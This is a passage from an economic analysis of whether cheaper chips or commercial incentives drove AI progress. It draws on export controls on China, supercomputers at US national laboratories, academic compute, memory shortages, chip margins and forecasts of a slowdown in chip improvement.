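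Prices have another drawback as a measure of efficiency. A company can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, for example by training a small model for much longer than usual or on the answers of a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that running costs can fall tenfold if the model is trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute. Customers then see a lower price because the company has moved some of its spending from running the model to training it.

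If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year and training compute grows 5x, effective compute grows 15x. Cheaper chips then account for about 15% of the growth, better algorithms for 41%, and spending, including longer training runs, for 45%. If efficiency instead improves 2x to 6x a year, the range in the 2026 safety report, chips account for between 12% and 17%.

But better algorithms also depend on compute. Most ideas for improving a model fail, and researchers can only find out which ones work by training models and comparing them. The 2026 safety report says that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute. This fits Hanson's view that better hardware makes better algorithms possible.

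Counting the indirect effect of cheaper chips, through experiments that improve efficiency, would make them more important but not dominant. If having more compute for experiments produced half of the gain in efficiency (in logarithms), and cheaper chips supplied 25% of the growth in that compute, as they did for training, their share of the growth in effective compute would rise from 15% to 20%. If experiments with more compute produced all of the gain, the share would be 25%, the same as for training compute alone.

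Nobody knows what fraction of AI's growth came from cheaper chips, because companies added staff while they were adding compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth of about 140% a year in staff at AI laboratories since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. When researchers and compute both grow this fast, it's hard to tell which produced the better algorithms, just as it was hard to separate the effects of experience and time in the learning-curve studies.

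### How much of the improvement in chips came from volume?

Even a 25% share isn't all due to economies of scale. Price-performance rises whenever a dollar buys more computing, and high production volume is only one reason that happens. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) lists denser transistors, chip designs for particular uses, shorter number formats, and better power supply and cooling as causes. Specialised features such as support for shorter number formats raised price-performance by up to ten times, on top of a general trend of doubling about every two years.

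Del Sozzo and colleagues also find that 16-bit circuits and tensor cores made Nvidia's best GPUs roughly ten times as fast at 16-bit work. At 41% a year, price-performance grew about 470-fold between 2007 and 2025. On a log scale, a tenfold gain is 37% of that. This probably exaggerates the new circuits' contribution, because they take up space on the chip and Nvidia can charge more for a chip that has them. Still, perhaps a third of the improvement came from engineers redesigning chips for neural-network arithmetic, mostly after AlexNet had shown there might be a market for it.

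This objection is right about economies of scale in the narrow sense. If volume caused half of the improvement in price-performance, it would directly account for only about 12% of the recent growth in training compute. But chip sales also paid for the designers' work, so the other half of the improvement is partly due to the market-size effect. That half does little to support Hall's explanation, because chip designers aren't the researchers he had in mind.

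### A small share can still be necessary

Knowing how much of AI's growth over a period came from cheaper chips isn't enough to work out what would have happened if chips had been expensive all along.

The largest training runs cost about $500 million. Compute per dollar rose 50- to 200-fold in the fifteen years before the 2024 safety report. At the earlier level, one such run would cost $25 billion to $100 billion, which is between half and twice what OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026. It's hard to imagine any company paying this for a single model, especially before it had evidence that large models work. Without cheaper chips, companies would have trained much smaller models, and some of the results that persuaded them to spend more would never have appeared.

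Decades of chip sales to PC owners and gamers made AI companies' later spending worthwhile, even if most of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from the spending itself. If only chips had improved, at 49% a year, the growth that AI companies achieved in five years would have taken about twenty. Better chips and the willingness to spend were both necessary, so their contributions don't have to add up to 100%.

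The calculation can also hide part of what cheap chips do, because companies may spend more when computing gets cheaper. Let ε be the percentage by which a company increases the compute it buys when the price falls by 1%. If ε is 1, it spends the same amount and gets more compute for it. If ε is 2, a 1.49x gain in price-performance makes it buy 2.2 times as much compute (1.49^2), and its spending rises by 49%. The accounting would then give half the credit for this growth to spending, although cheaper chips had caused all of it. In general,

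share caused by cheaper chips = ε × share in the accounts

If ε is 2, cheaper chips would have caused about half of the growth in training compute. For them to have caused all of it, ε would have to be about 4.

Recent spending suggests that companies weren't simply responding to lower chip prices. From the beginning of 2023 to the middle of 2024, price-performance improved by only about 6% a year, according to Epoch's sales data, while quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion to $27 billion. The release of ChatGPT shortly before this period is a much better explanation, because companies expected to earn money from similar products. This profit motive is different from the change in researchers' incentives that Hall described.

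## Companies with few chips and public laboratories with many

Another way to separate the effects of chips and incentives is to compare groups that have one without the other. Chinese AI companies want to make money but can't freely buy leading-edge chips. US national laboratories have had enormous supercomputers but no products to sell. Most universities have neither commercial incentives nor much compute.

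### What chips Chinese companies can get

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These restrictions are something like a natural experiment, because Chinese companies didn't choose to have fewer chips.

Feith (2026) estimated in *AI and the American Dream* that the 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would be 1% to 2% of US AI computing capacity. The document is Senate testimony in favour of stricter controls, and its figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) projected that US companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's flagship chip at the time, and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000. The lower Huawei figure came from analysts who expected manufacturing bottlenecks to reduce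 its output.

That projection is a year old, and a newer one is higher. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their total computing power would equal that of about 880,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. That is just under 4% of Nvidia's total, and it would be a smaller percentage of the US total because Nvidia isn't the only US chip designer.

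High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower kind, and most of the rest will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

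Huawei also gets fewer working chips from each wafer. IFP cites yields of 5% to 20% for Huawei's AI chips and assumes at least 60% for Nvidia's. If Huawei's yield were 12.5% and Nvidia's 60%, Huawei would spend almost five times as much on wafers for each working chip of the same size. Epoch AI thinks low yields are why Huawei made the processor dies in its newest chip about 40% smaller than in the previous one, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. If the new chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides less than a third as much 4-bit computing per dollar as a $40,000 Nvidia B300.

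Chinese companies have other sources, though. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, and most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling went undetected. A second method, which multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, gives a similar estimate.

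Companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found no public figure for the amount rented, because cloud providers don't share one. According to Feith, Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries could apparently also buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a loophole until the end of May 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States, but this counts chips by location, not by who uses them.

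### How far behind are Chinese models?

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag behind the best models overall is a rough measure of China's. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the older leader.

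Government testers have found similar gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a wider range of abilities and found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old (CAISI, 2026).

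More recent evidence is mixed. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the US lead on one benchmark, LiveBench, fell from 15% to 3% during the year. But a few percentage points can represent a lot of progress when the best models already score above 80%. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on joint UK–US hacking tests in July, while top US models averaged 76.2%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that China's overall lag could grow to nine months.

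Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune their models to the tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

### Is the lag as long as the chip shortage predicts?

If a company has a fraction f of the leader's compute and uses the same methods, its models should be as good as the leader's were T years earlier:

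T = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

Here g is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute, about 15x at recent rates. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute should then be about ten months behind. The lag would be about twelve months if algorithmic efficiency improved 2x a year instead of 3x, and about eight months if it improved 6x.

A tenth is a reasonable guess for individual models. The table uses Epoch AI's training compute estimates and its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative.

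| Model | Company | Release | Training compute (10^24 calculations) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 within six months, with about an eleventh of the compute. Alibaba's model also scored higher than an OpenAI model that used the same amount of compute. However, the uncertainty intervals overlap, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model it was giving away.

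Chinese companies seem to do better than their chips predict, because public benchmarks show a lag of four to six months and the calculation gives eight to twelve. But if the true lag is nearly twice what the benchmarks show, it is close to the calculated one, which leaves little for unusual skill or motivation to explain.

Distillation is another reason for caution. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves compute because the stronger model's owner has already done the training needed to produce good answers. Feith accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale without permission, and the Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) makes similar allegations. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories dispute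 that distillation explains their progress. If it does explain much of their progress, Chinese models depend partly on American chips that aren't counted in their training compute. Distillation would also help these laboratories follow the leaders more than overtake them.

Money is another confounder. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the Chinese firms would probably buy fewer chips even without export controls. They may also have different aims. Chan argues in written testimony to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers and companies are more interested in efficiency and several other goals than in one race to the most advanced AI. Their prices are consistent with an interest in efficiency. In AISI's tests, one long hacking attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek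 V4-Pro at advertised prices, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Still, Chinese companies often name chips as their main constraint. When the US recently tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases. This is only one report about one company, but the rule change was sudden and came from outside the company, so it is better evidence than the average gap between the countries.

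The comparison between Chinese and American companies mainly tests the effect of chips, because both have commercial incentives. It suggests that a shortage of chips sets a company back by months rather than decades, at least if the company can learn from a leader that has plenty. It can't show whether company researchers do better work than academics.

### Supercomputers at the national laboratories

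The US Department of Energy's national laboratories had enough AI-suitable chips to train a leading language model well before any company released one as large as GPT-3. Summit, a supercomputer that opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2018, had about 27,600 Nvidia V100 GPUs. OpenAI used the same type of chip to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and the training took about 3.1 × 10^23 calculations. Each V100 could do up to 125 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. If each ran at a fifth of that speed, Summit could have done as many calculations as GPT-3's training took in about five days.

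Its successor, Frontier, has about 37,600 AMD GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 calculations. At 30% of their top speed, Frontier's GPUs could do that many in about eight weeks.

No US national laboratory appears to have trained a leading general-purpose language model. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, the largest self-supervised model that Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues identified from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Its developers used Oak Ridge's supercomputers and Google's AI chips, but training it took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model.

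The way the laboratories allocate time on their machines explains a lot of this. The INCITE programme awards about 60% of the time on the largest computers at Oak Ridge and Argonne National Laboratories through a yearly competition open to scientists from many fields. A typical award on Frontier has been about half a million to a million node-hours, each an hour on one of the machine's roughly 9,400 computers. Training a model like GPT-4 would take almost 13 million. The laboratories would have had to turn away many projects on climate, materials and fusion to train one such model. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, mainly runs simulations of nuclear weapons.

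Chip type is a weaker explanation. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, so the laboratories choose chips that handle these well, and AMD's software for neural networks was less mature than Nvidia's. But Summit used the same GPUs as OpenAI. In 2023, Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge also tested language models with 175 billion and one trillion parameters on Frontier's AMD chips, and reached 36% and 32% of the chips' top speed. They didn't train the models to completion, but the speeds indicate that the hardware could handle such training.

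Staffing probably mattered more. A public laboratory has experts in running large computers, but it can't easily match the salaries AI companies pay people who know how to train large models. In 2018, few people expected a bigger language model to be worth millions of dollars, so Oak Ridge would also have needed someone willing to take that risk.

All this is evidence that chips alone aren't enough. It is less clear that commercial incentives made the difference. OpenAI was a non-profit until 2019, and by then it had made the first two GPT models. It had a small group of people who wanted to build general AI and could spend most of their resources on one approach. The national laboratories reward results, as Hall would have liked, but the results they want are mostly in physics, energy and defence.

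The laboratories no longer have many chips by company standards. El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a planned Argonne system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Such a machine would be a better test of what public researchers can do with modern AI chips, if enough of it is used for a single training run.

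### Universities with little compute, and one group with more

Besiroglu and colleagues measured the gap between universities and companies using 2,333 papers from NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2021. Teams with company members reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did, and around 30% of them had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. (Faster hardware would explain how companies could do more with the similar GPU-hours that Gelles and colleagues found.)

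Universities working alone built only one of the 23 models released in 2022 with over a billion parameters, and academics increasingly studied models that companies had already trained. The number of NeurIPS papers using Google's BERT language model or its close variants rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at about 1.2 million papers in 25 subfields. When words such as "GPU" became 10% more common in a subfield's abstracts, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.7%. This could mean that expensive research pushes academics out. It could also mean that companies enter a subfield because it has become useful, and bring their chips with them.

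Access was still poor in 2024, when Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. Most had between one and eight GPUs, and only about 10% had access to H100s. The Brown team also found a way to train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days on four GPUs. Its original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, so the new method needed less than half as many GPU-days. Academics can improve efficiency when they have a reason to, such as a shortage of chips.

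There is little good evidence about what academics do with much more compute, because nobody seems to have allocated large amounts at random and tracked the results. The best example of academics using that much is probably Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. They trained its larger version on up to 4,096 Nvidia GPUs at the public centre.

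Apertus is a useful comparison because it closely matches Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in size and amount of training data. Both models have about 70 billion adjustable numbers and were trained on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training takes roughly six calculations per adjustable number per token, so each model needed about 6.3 × 10^24 calculations, slightly more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5.

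On tests of general language understanding, the basic version of Apertus was about level with Llama. The version trained to follow instructions was weaker at maths and coding than comparable company models. Meta had released its Llama model 14 months earlier. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the Swiss team behind Apertus should have needed less than a third of Meta's compute to match Llama.

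This is evidence for the incentive explanation, since it suggests that companies get more out of the same compute. But the Swiss team deliberately made its task harder by training on more than a thousand languages, respecting website owners' requests not to use their data, and publishing its methods. It also had less experience than Meta. A university team that only wanted the highest scores might have done better, although the Swiss team's choice of other goals is itself an example of different incentives.

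### What the comparisons support

| Group | Commercial incentives | Compute | What the result supports | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | Strong | Restricted | Fewer chips slow a company down, but it can stay within about a year of the leaders | Distillation, smuggled and rented chips, smaller budgets |
| US national laboratories | Weak | Very large until the early 2020s | Chips alone don't produce leading language models | Mission, allocation rules, staffing |
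| Most universities | Weak | Small | Little about either cause, because both are missing | Funding, engineering staff, choice of topics |
| Apertus team | Weak | Similar to some company models | Companies may use the same compute more effectively | Legal and language goals, less experience |

Nobody assigned these groups at random. People who wanted to build large language models tended to join companies, and investors gave those companies money for chips once the models worked. Governments bought supercomputers for scientists who wanted to do something else. The Chinese companies didn't choose the export controls, but the US government imposed them partly because it worried about how capable those companies might become.

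The groups also learn from one another. Chinese companies and the Swiss team both started with methods that researchers elsewhere had published, many of them at American companies with plenty of chips. Their results show how well a group can follow earlier work with less compute or different incentives, which is probably much easier than doing that work first.

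## Whether AI's own demand makes chips cheaper

Gamers had already paid for most of the research behind the graphics cards that trained AlexNet. AI companies are now the main customers, so they can't rely as much on others to pay for research. If economies of scale still work as they did for games, AI's own purchases should make AI chips cheaper. So far, the surge in demand has mostly made parts scarcer and raised their prices, but the long-run effect could be different.

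### From minor customer to main customer

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of this, or 93%, and gaming and everything else Nvidia sells brought in the rest. In the year to January 2016, data centres brought in 7% of Nvidia's revenue.

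TSMC makes chips for many industries, so the change there is less extreme. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* gives the split of TSMC's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı* gives the split a year earlier. The table converts the shares into dollars.

| TSMC revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
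|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $18.9 billion (57%) | $31.8 billion (68%) |
| Smartphones | $9.9 billion (30%) | $9.8 billion (21%) |
| Everything else | $4.3 billion (13%) | $5.1 billion (11%) |

Almost all of TSMC's growth came from high-performance computing, while revenue from phones stayed flat. But that high-performance category also includes demanding work unrelated to AI, so these figures overstate AI's share.

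Epoch AI estimated that share more directly, from the number of AI chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced in 2025 and the parts each chip needed. The four companies used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (by value) and over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining processors and memory in one package. But they used only about 12% of the wafers made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes. The estimates are rough, because companies don't publish their chip volumes or yields, but such errors are far too small to explain the gap between 12% and 90%.

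So in 2025, buyers of phones and laptops were still helping to pay for the fabs that made AI processors, but hardly anyone outside AI was helping to pay for the packaging lines or high-bandwidth memory. Any economies of scale in packaging and high-bandwidth memory therefore have to come from AI's own demand.

The AI industry is certainly spending enough on chips to create economies of scale. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, $200 billion at Alphabet, $175 billion at Microsoft and $150 billion at Meta. The total is close to the $740 billion that Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* gives, citing the Financial Times. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, compared with $113 billion a year earlier. Most of the money went on chips and data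 centres.

### Why prices rose first

Demand has grown faster than manufacturers can build new factories. TSMC's managers say that demand for AI chips is still far above what they can supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026) reports that TSMC is building about 20 factories around the world, but these can't relieve a shortage until they open.

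New competitors can't relieve it quickly either. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main parts of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies, in which a few firms earn high profit margins. A new chipmaker would need money for a fab and staff who know how to get acceptable yields from it.

The shortage is most severe in memory. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports estimates by the market research firm TrendForce that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025 and would rise another 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026. Together, those increases would more than double the price in six months.

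Worldwide DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. That was 369% more than a year earlier, although shipments grew only about 4%. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold (4.69/1.04). Part of this increase comes from a shift to more expensive kinds of memory, but most of it must be higher prices for similar products.

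Shipments grew so little partly because manufacturers moved their newest production lines to server memory and high-bandwidth memory. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. A manufacturer that switches a line to high-bandwidth memory can therefore make less memory in total.

DRAM prices are now rising more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a forecast of a 10–15% rise in ordinary DRAM prices in the last quarter of 2026. TrendForce expects increases to shrink to 0–5% a quarter by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Even so, TrendForce's forecasts imply that prices will be 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

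*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said leading manufacturers would cut DRAM supply by 30–50% for the next two or three quarters. If the sources are right, TrendForce's forecast for early 2027 looks too low. But the industry is negotiating prices, so its sources have reasons to exaggerate a shortage.

### Phones and gaming cards

AI's demand is making memory more expensive for other buyers. UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026) reports that smartphone production keeps shrinking as memory prices rise. PC makers are putting smaller drives in their mainstream models to save money. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has also blamed expensive components, along with economic uncertainty, for the pressure on consumer markets.

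The evidence on gaming GPUs is weaker. UA.News' *Nvidia will cut production of graphics processors for gaming graphics cards* (2026) reports that Nvidia will ship 20–30% fewer gaming chips to card makers between November 2026 and January 2027. Leon's *PC Gamers Face Another Price Squeeze as NVIDIA Slashes Gaming GPU Supply* (2026) gives the same range, but both reports rely on posts on one Chinese forum. Their figures for supply cuts earlier in the year also differ. UA.News gives 30–40% for the first half, while Leon gives 15–20% in January.

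A statement by the card maker ASUS is more reliable. In January the company said memory shortages had temporarily reduced its output of two gaming cards, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shifted 75% Of GPU Supply* (2026). At about the same time, Nvidia reportedly raised its prices for card makers, who buy the GPU and its memory together (TweakTown's *NVIDIA increases GeForce RTX GPU pricing for its partners* (2026)).

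Nvidia's revenue outside data centres still grew 42% in the year to October. This doesn't rule out a shortage of gaming cards, since higher prices can increase revenue even when a company sells fewer cards.

### The cost of a chip and its price

Economies of scale lower the cost of making a chip, but buyers pay its price. The difference is the gross margin m, the share of revenue left after production costs:

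price = cost / (1 − m)

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, so on average it charged almost four times what its products cost to produce. If competition brought the margin down to 50%, its prices would fall by about half without any improvement in manufacturing.

Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% next quarter because it is honouring old prices while its costs rise. At a margin of 71.5%, $100 worth of products costs Nvidia $28.50 to produce, up 13% from $25.20. Customers aren't paying for this increase yet, but Nvidia plans to change its prices in its next financial year.

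Nvidia's costs include the prices its suppliers charge. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, and Samsung, a large memory manufacturer, forecast an operating profit more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for AI chips grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Memory's share of that spending rose from 52% at the beginning of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while processor dies stayed at 13–14%.

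Putting these figures together gives a rough idea of how little of an AI chip's price comes from manufacturing the processor. For every $100 a customer pays, Nvidia spends about $25 on production. If 13% of that goes on the processor die, TSMC gets about $3.30, and its own production costs take up only about $1.10. If TSMC learned to make the die for 20% less and everyone passed on the saving, the customer would pay 22 cents less. (The calculation combines figures from different quarters and treats Nvidia's costs as if they were all components, but correcting this wouldn't make the die a large part of the price.)

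Memory matters much more. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of it, or 2,304 gigabits, which would cost about $7,000 to $13,000.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their budgets grow by 50%. That would leave about 9% less money for everything else. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, which is hard to reconcile with such a drop, so the 68% is probably too high. But under either forecast, a larger budget will buy much less extra computing than the dollar figures suggest.

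### What happens if spending stops growing?

Prices during a shortage are weak evidence about the long run. Vladimir Nesov and Benjamin Todd discussed the long run in the comments on Nesov's 2025 post "Slowdown After 2028". The post considers what would happen if AI didn't become transformative and companies could no longer increase their spending. Nesov didn't particularly expect this, but couldn't confidently rule it out.

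In this scenario, the compute of the largest training systems grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, mainly because companies spend more. After that, growth has to come mostly from cheaper hardware. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, another 2,000-fold increase takes about 22.5 years.

Todd thought this might be too optimistic, because better hardware also depends on spending. He argued that research budgets probably have to grow exponentially to keep up the rate of improvement. If spending on chips levelled off, research budgets at companies like Nvidia would too, and the improvement in hardware might fall almost to zero.

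Nesov agreed that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance stalled, but used 1.4x as a concrete starting point rather than a firm prediction. The trend had lasted for decades even though nobody could reliably predict which technology would continue it. Nesov also thought the trend should cover the cost of a whole data centre, so that savings outside the chips, for example from better packaging, would count too.

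Nesov doubted Todd's main point but didn't dismiss it. Semiconductor advances take many years, so the rapid growth in spending between 2022 and 2030 may not have had its full effect yet. If experience turned out to matter a lot, hardware could keep improving well in the 2030s. But Nesov saw no clear sign that experience had been a major factor recently, and so had no strong reason to expect it to become one.

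Another commenter tried to derive the 1.4x from growth in transistor density of about 25% a year and better chip design, which had added about 10%. Todd replied that the growth in density resulted from growing investment, most of which would in future come from AI. He conceded that sales of phones and other products might fund enough research to keep density growing.

The commenter also expected a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin shrank. Nesov objected that the margin was only about 25% of the cost of a data centre. Nesov cited figures that put Nvidia's products at about $22 billion of a $50 billion data centre. At a 75% margin, Nvidia's gross profit would be about a third of the total, somewhat more than 25%. Removing all of that profit would give buyers 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, or a little over a year's progress at 1.4x a year.

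### Has the AI boom made chips improve faster?

Recent data appear to fit Todd's view. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, or 1.7 doublings a year. If cost falls 20% with each doubling, as it did for memory chips, computing should become about 1.47x as cost-effective each year, close to the measured rate of 1.49x since 2023.

But steady improvement unrelated to demand would produce much the same numbers. The price-performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs improved by 41% a year between 2007 and 2025, and for much of that time AI accounted for few sales. In the first eighteen months after ChatGPT came out, price-performance improved much more slowly than that, even though spending on AI chips soared. Nesov therefore seems right that nobody can yet see a clear experience effect from AI's demand. That may be only because the research takes longer than the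 boom has lasted.

Transistors have hardly been getting cheaper. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, Khan and Mann (2020) estimated that a foundry charged $9,346 for a 7-nanometre wafer and $16,988 for a 5-nanometre one, an increase of 82%. TSMC said the 5-nanometre process fitted about 80% more logic transistors into the same area. The price per logic transistor therefore stayed about the same, and other circuits on the chip shrank less.

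The 2-nanometre process may be worse value than the 3-nanometre one. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, but press reports have put them at about $30,000 for 2 nanometres and about $20,000 for 3 nanometres. TSMC promises that density will rise by at least 15%. If it rises by 15% and the price by half, each transistor costs about 30% more (1.5/1.15). Customers may still want the new process because its chips use less power.

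Some of this extra cost should be temporary. TSMC attributed the recent fall in its gross margin mainly to starting 2-nanometre production, and costs usually fall as engineers improve the yield. But transistors won't get cheaper until those savings outweigh the added cost of a more complicated process.

### Do chip makers' research budgets follow their sales?

Todd's argument also requires research spending to rise with sales, and it does, but more slowly. NVIDIA's operating expenses, which are mostly for research and development, were $8.2 billion in the quarter before its latest one. That was 54% more than a year earlier, while revenue grew 106%. TSMC's operating expenses also go mostly on research. Its margins imply that they rose 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from about $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion, while its revenue in dollars grew 41%.

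So a company's research budget could keep growing for a while after its sales stopped growing. Nvidia's operating profit in the same quarter was $64 billion. It could have doubled its operating expenses and given up only about 13% of that profit. Shareholders might not like this in a shrinking market, but the company could afford it.

Even a flat research budget wouldn't stop progress at once. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort had to grow by about 6.7% a year to keep the rate of improvement constant, because each improvement made the next one harder to find.

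Suppose that research effort stops growing. Improvements still make later ones harder, but they now arrive more slowly, so the difficulty also rises more slowly. If the yearly improvement (in logarithms) was g when research stopped growing, then after t years it is

g / (1 + 0.067t)

After ten years, progress would be about 60% as fast as before, and after twenty years it would be 43% as fast. An improvement of 1.4x a year would slow to about 1.22x after ten years and 1.15x after twenty.

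This goes against Todd's suggestion that improvement might fall almost to zero, but supports his broader point. Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase would take 22 to 23 years at a constant 1.4x a year, but more than 50 with the slowdown in this formula. The formula assumes that the relationship for transistor density also holds for price-performance, which is uncertain, and that no new kind of chip makes progress easier.

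Todd conceded that phone sales could fund some of the research. But phones bring TSMC only about $39 billion a year at the current rate, and expensive memory is limiting phone production. If AI spending fell sharply, phone sales would probably fund slower progress than the industry makes now.

A fall in AI spending is quite possible. Bank of America estimates that the largest buyers could spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses bring in. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of -$45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. TSMC's chief executive calls the company's planning for 2027 prudent, though he sees no slowdown in AI demand yet.

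At first, a slowdown would probably make chips cheaper. Nvidia has committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, and its finance chief has indicated that it could help suppliers pay for expansion. If the new factories open just as demand weakens, suppliers will have to cut prices to keep the factories busy. AI researchers could have several years of cheap computing before the loss of research money slowed the next generations of chips.

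### Specialised chips and the shared market

High margins also encourage large customers to design their own chips. This could divide the buyers who used to share the cost of chip research.

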